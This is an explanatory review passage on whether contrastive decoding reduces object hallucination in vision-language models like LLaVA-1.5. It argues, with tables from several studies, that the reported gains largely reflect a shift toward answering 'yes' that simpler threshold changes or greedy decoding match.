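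Yin and colleagues found that adding noise to an image makes LLaVA-1.5 answer "no" much more often. On the random version of POPE, its yes-rate fell from 39.2% with the original photographs to 28.2% with noisy ones. The model seems to miss real objects in the degraded image, although the method's designers expected it to invent objects. In one example, it counted four uncut fruits in the original picture, then three, two and none as the noise increased. Because the noisy image's scores lean towards "no", subtracting them moves the final answer towards "yes".

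### Crude methods that work as well

Yin and colleagues tested whether the gains on POPE came from anything more than this shift by inventing two methods unrelated to detecting objects. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. The error rates below follow from the published accuracies and yes-rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO photographs. Self-introspective decoding is a contrastive method that degrades the input by keeping only the image tokens that receive the least attention.

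| Method | False denials | Fabrications, random | Fabrications, adversarial | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 2.1% | 9.0% | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 15.0% | 7.8% | 21.2% | 88.6% | 81.9% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 19.7% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 87.9% | 82.3% |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 22.2% | 2.6% | 10.3% | 87.6% | 83.7% |
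| Close calls become "yes" | 16.2% | 4.6% | 16.5% | 89.6% | 83.6% |

Visual contrastive decoding removed more than a third of the false denials, though some of those denials may have been correct, since POPE's labels contain errors. The method also more than doubled the fabrications, which lowered accuracy on POPE's adversarial version. Changing "no" to "yes" when the model was nearly undecided removed nearly as many denials with fewer fabrications, although this only moves the threshold for answering "yes".

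Yin and colleagues conclude that contrastive decoding fails to reduce hallucinations. That is fair for a method meant to stop models from inventing objects, but for false denials it is more accurate to say that the method helps and a simpler change helps about as much. *Two Causes, Not One*, by Si and colleagues, found the same trade-off between denials and fabrications, but two of the three researchers on Yin's paper also worked on it, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

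Part of contrastive decoding's reported benefit comes from the fact that many papers compare it with sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8% when asked about a phone that isn't in the image. Sampling would wrongly answer "Yes" about once in 11 tries, while greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, would answer "No" every time.

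Contrastive methods usually exclude any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of one tenth, the cut-off in this example is 9.12%, which excludes "Yes" and guarantees the right answer. On its own, without a degraded image, this rule raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4% with sampling on the random version of POPE. Greedy decoding reached 87.1%.

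The choice of decoding also affects denials slightly. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly denied about 27% of the listed objects with sampling and 24% with greedy decoding.

### One constant for every question

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether contrastive methods shift the model's threshold for answering "yes" or help it distinguish present from absent objects. This group, separate from Yin and colleagues, used LLaVA-1.5-7B and 9,000 POPE questions. They calculated each method's average effect on the yes-minus-no score, then added that average to every question's score in place of the method's own adjustments. If the individual adjustments carry useful information, accuracy should fall.

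| Method | Yes-rate | False denials | Accuracy | Accuracy with the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 41.2% | 23.3% | 85.5% | |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 48.2% | 16.8% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 44.3% | 19.8% | 85.9% | 86.4% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 40.0% | 25.0% | 85.0% | 84.9% |

For the two methods that degrade the visual input, replacing the individual adjustments with a constant that uses no information about the picture raised accuracy. Contrastive methods don't all push answers in the same direction. Instruction contrastive decoding, which instead adds a misleading instruction to the prompt, moved answers slightly towards "no" and increased false denials.

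The best single constant, 0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.9%, higher than any of the three methods. Adding 0.84 means answering "yes" whenever that answer's probability is above 30% instead of 50%. Bendre and colleagues chose this constant using the same questions they scored it on, which slightly inflates its accuracy. The comparison with each method's average effect is less affected, because they didn't choose those averages for their accuracy.

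They also checked whether visual contrastive decoding lowered the score of a wrong "yes" more than that of a right one. When one wrong and one right "yes" were paired at random, the wrong one's score had the less favourable change 52.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no connection. The method pushed 96.5% of the wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes". Self-introspective decoding reached 69.1% in the paired comparison, so its score changes do carry some information about whether the object is there.

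This last check covers only questions that the model answered "yes". Testing whether the method helps with false denials requires comparing wrong "no" answers with right ones, to see whether the method raises the score more when the object is really there. The experiment with constants includes questions answered "no" and gives little reason to expect that it does, but it covers only one model, from 2023.

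### Evidence in favour of contrastive decoding

Ren and colleagues proposed NoLan after Yin and colleagues published their criticism. NoLan uses no image in place of the degraded one, so it subtracts the score the model gives when it has only the question. They report that NoLan beats ordinary decoding on POPE in every case, but the ordinary decoding they compare it with is sampling.

With COCO photographs and random absent objects, the simpler version of NoLan raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 86.7%, close to the 87.1% that greedy decoding had reached in tests by Yin and colleagues. The false-denial rate implied by Ren and colleagues' figures fell from 27.2% to 23.9%, also about what greedy decoding achieves. A likely reason is that the formula doubles the score from the real image. This widens the gap between "yes" and "no", so sampling picks the more likely answer more often. The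 fuller version of NoLan might do better, but its figures imply false-denial rates of 17% to 23% on the same questions, which is too inconsistent to tell.

Gains on multiple-choice tests are harder to dismiss, because a shift towards "yes" can't explain them when the options are not "yes" and "no". Pan and colleagues compared their own method with visual contrastive decoding, which improved all six models on all five tests, by 0.2 to 3.5 points. The rule that excludes unlikely tokens could explain some of these gains if the answers without contrastive decoding were sampled. Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding both with and without contrastive decoding, and found that the contrastive method lowered LLaVA-1.5's MME benchmark score from 1,475 to 1,390.

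Visual contrastive decoding may also make descriptions a little more complete. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that most remedies for fabrication reduced LLaVA-1.5's coverage of real objects on AMBER, but this method raised it from 51.0% to 52.1%. However, Bendre and colleagues found that it hardly changed the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object, which was 57.4% with sampling and 57.2% with the method. Greedy decoding lowered that share to 50.0%.

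Moving the threshold can still be the right choice when one error is worse than the other. If a model's probabilities are reliable, the best rule is to answer "yes" when the probability is above:

cost of a fabrication / (cost of a fabrication + cost of a false denial)

If missing a shadow on a lung is four times as bad as reporting one that isn't there, the model should report a shadow whenever its probability is above 20%. A developer can apply this threshold without a second run on a degraded image, but needs access to the model's probabilities. Those probabilities should come from a direct answer, because after a long chain of thought the probability of "no" partly reflects how often the model has already written "no".
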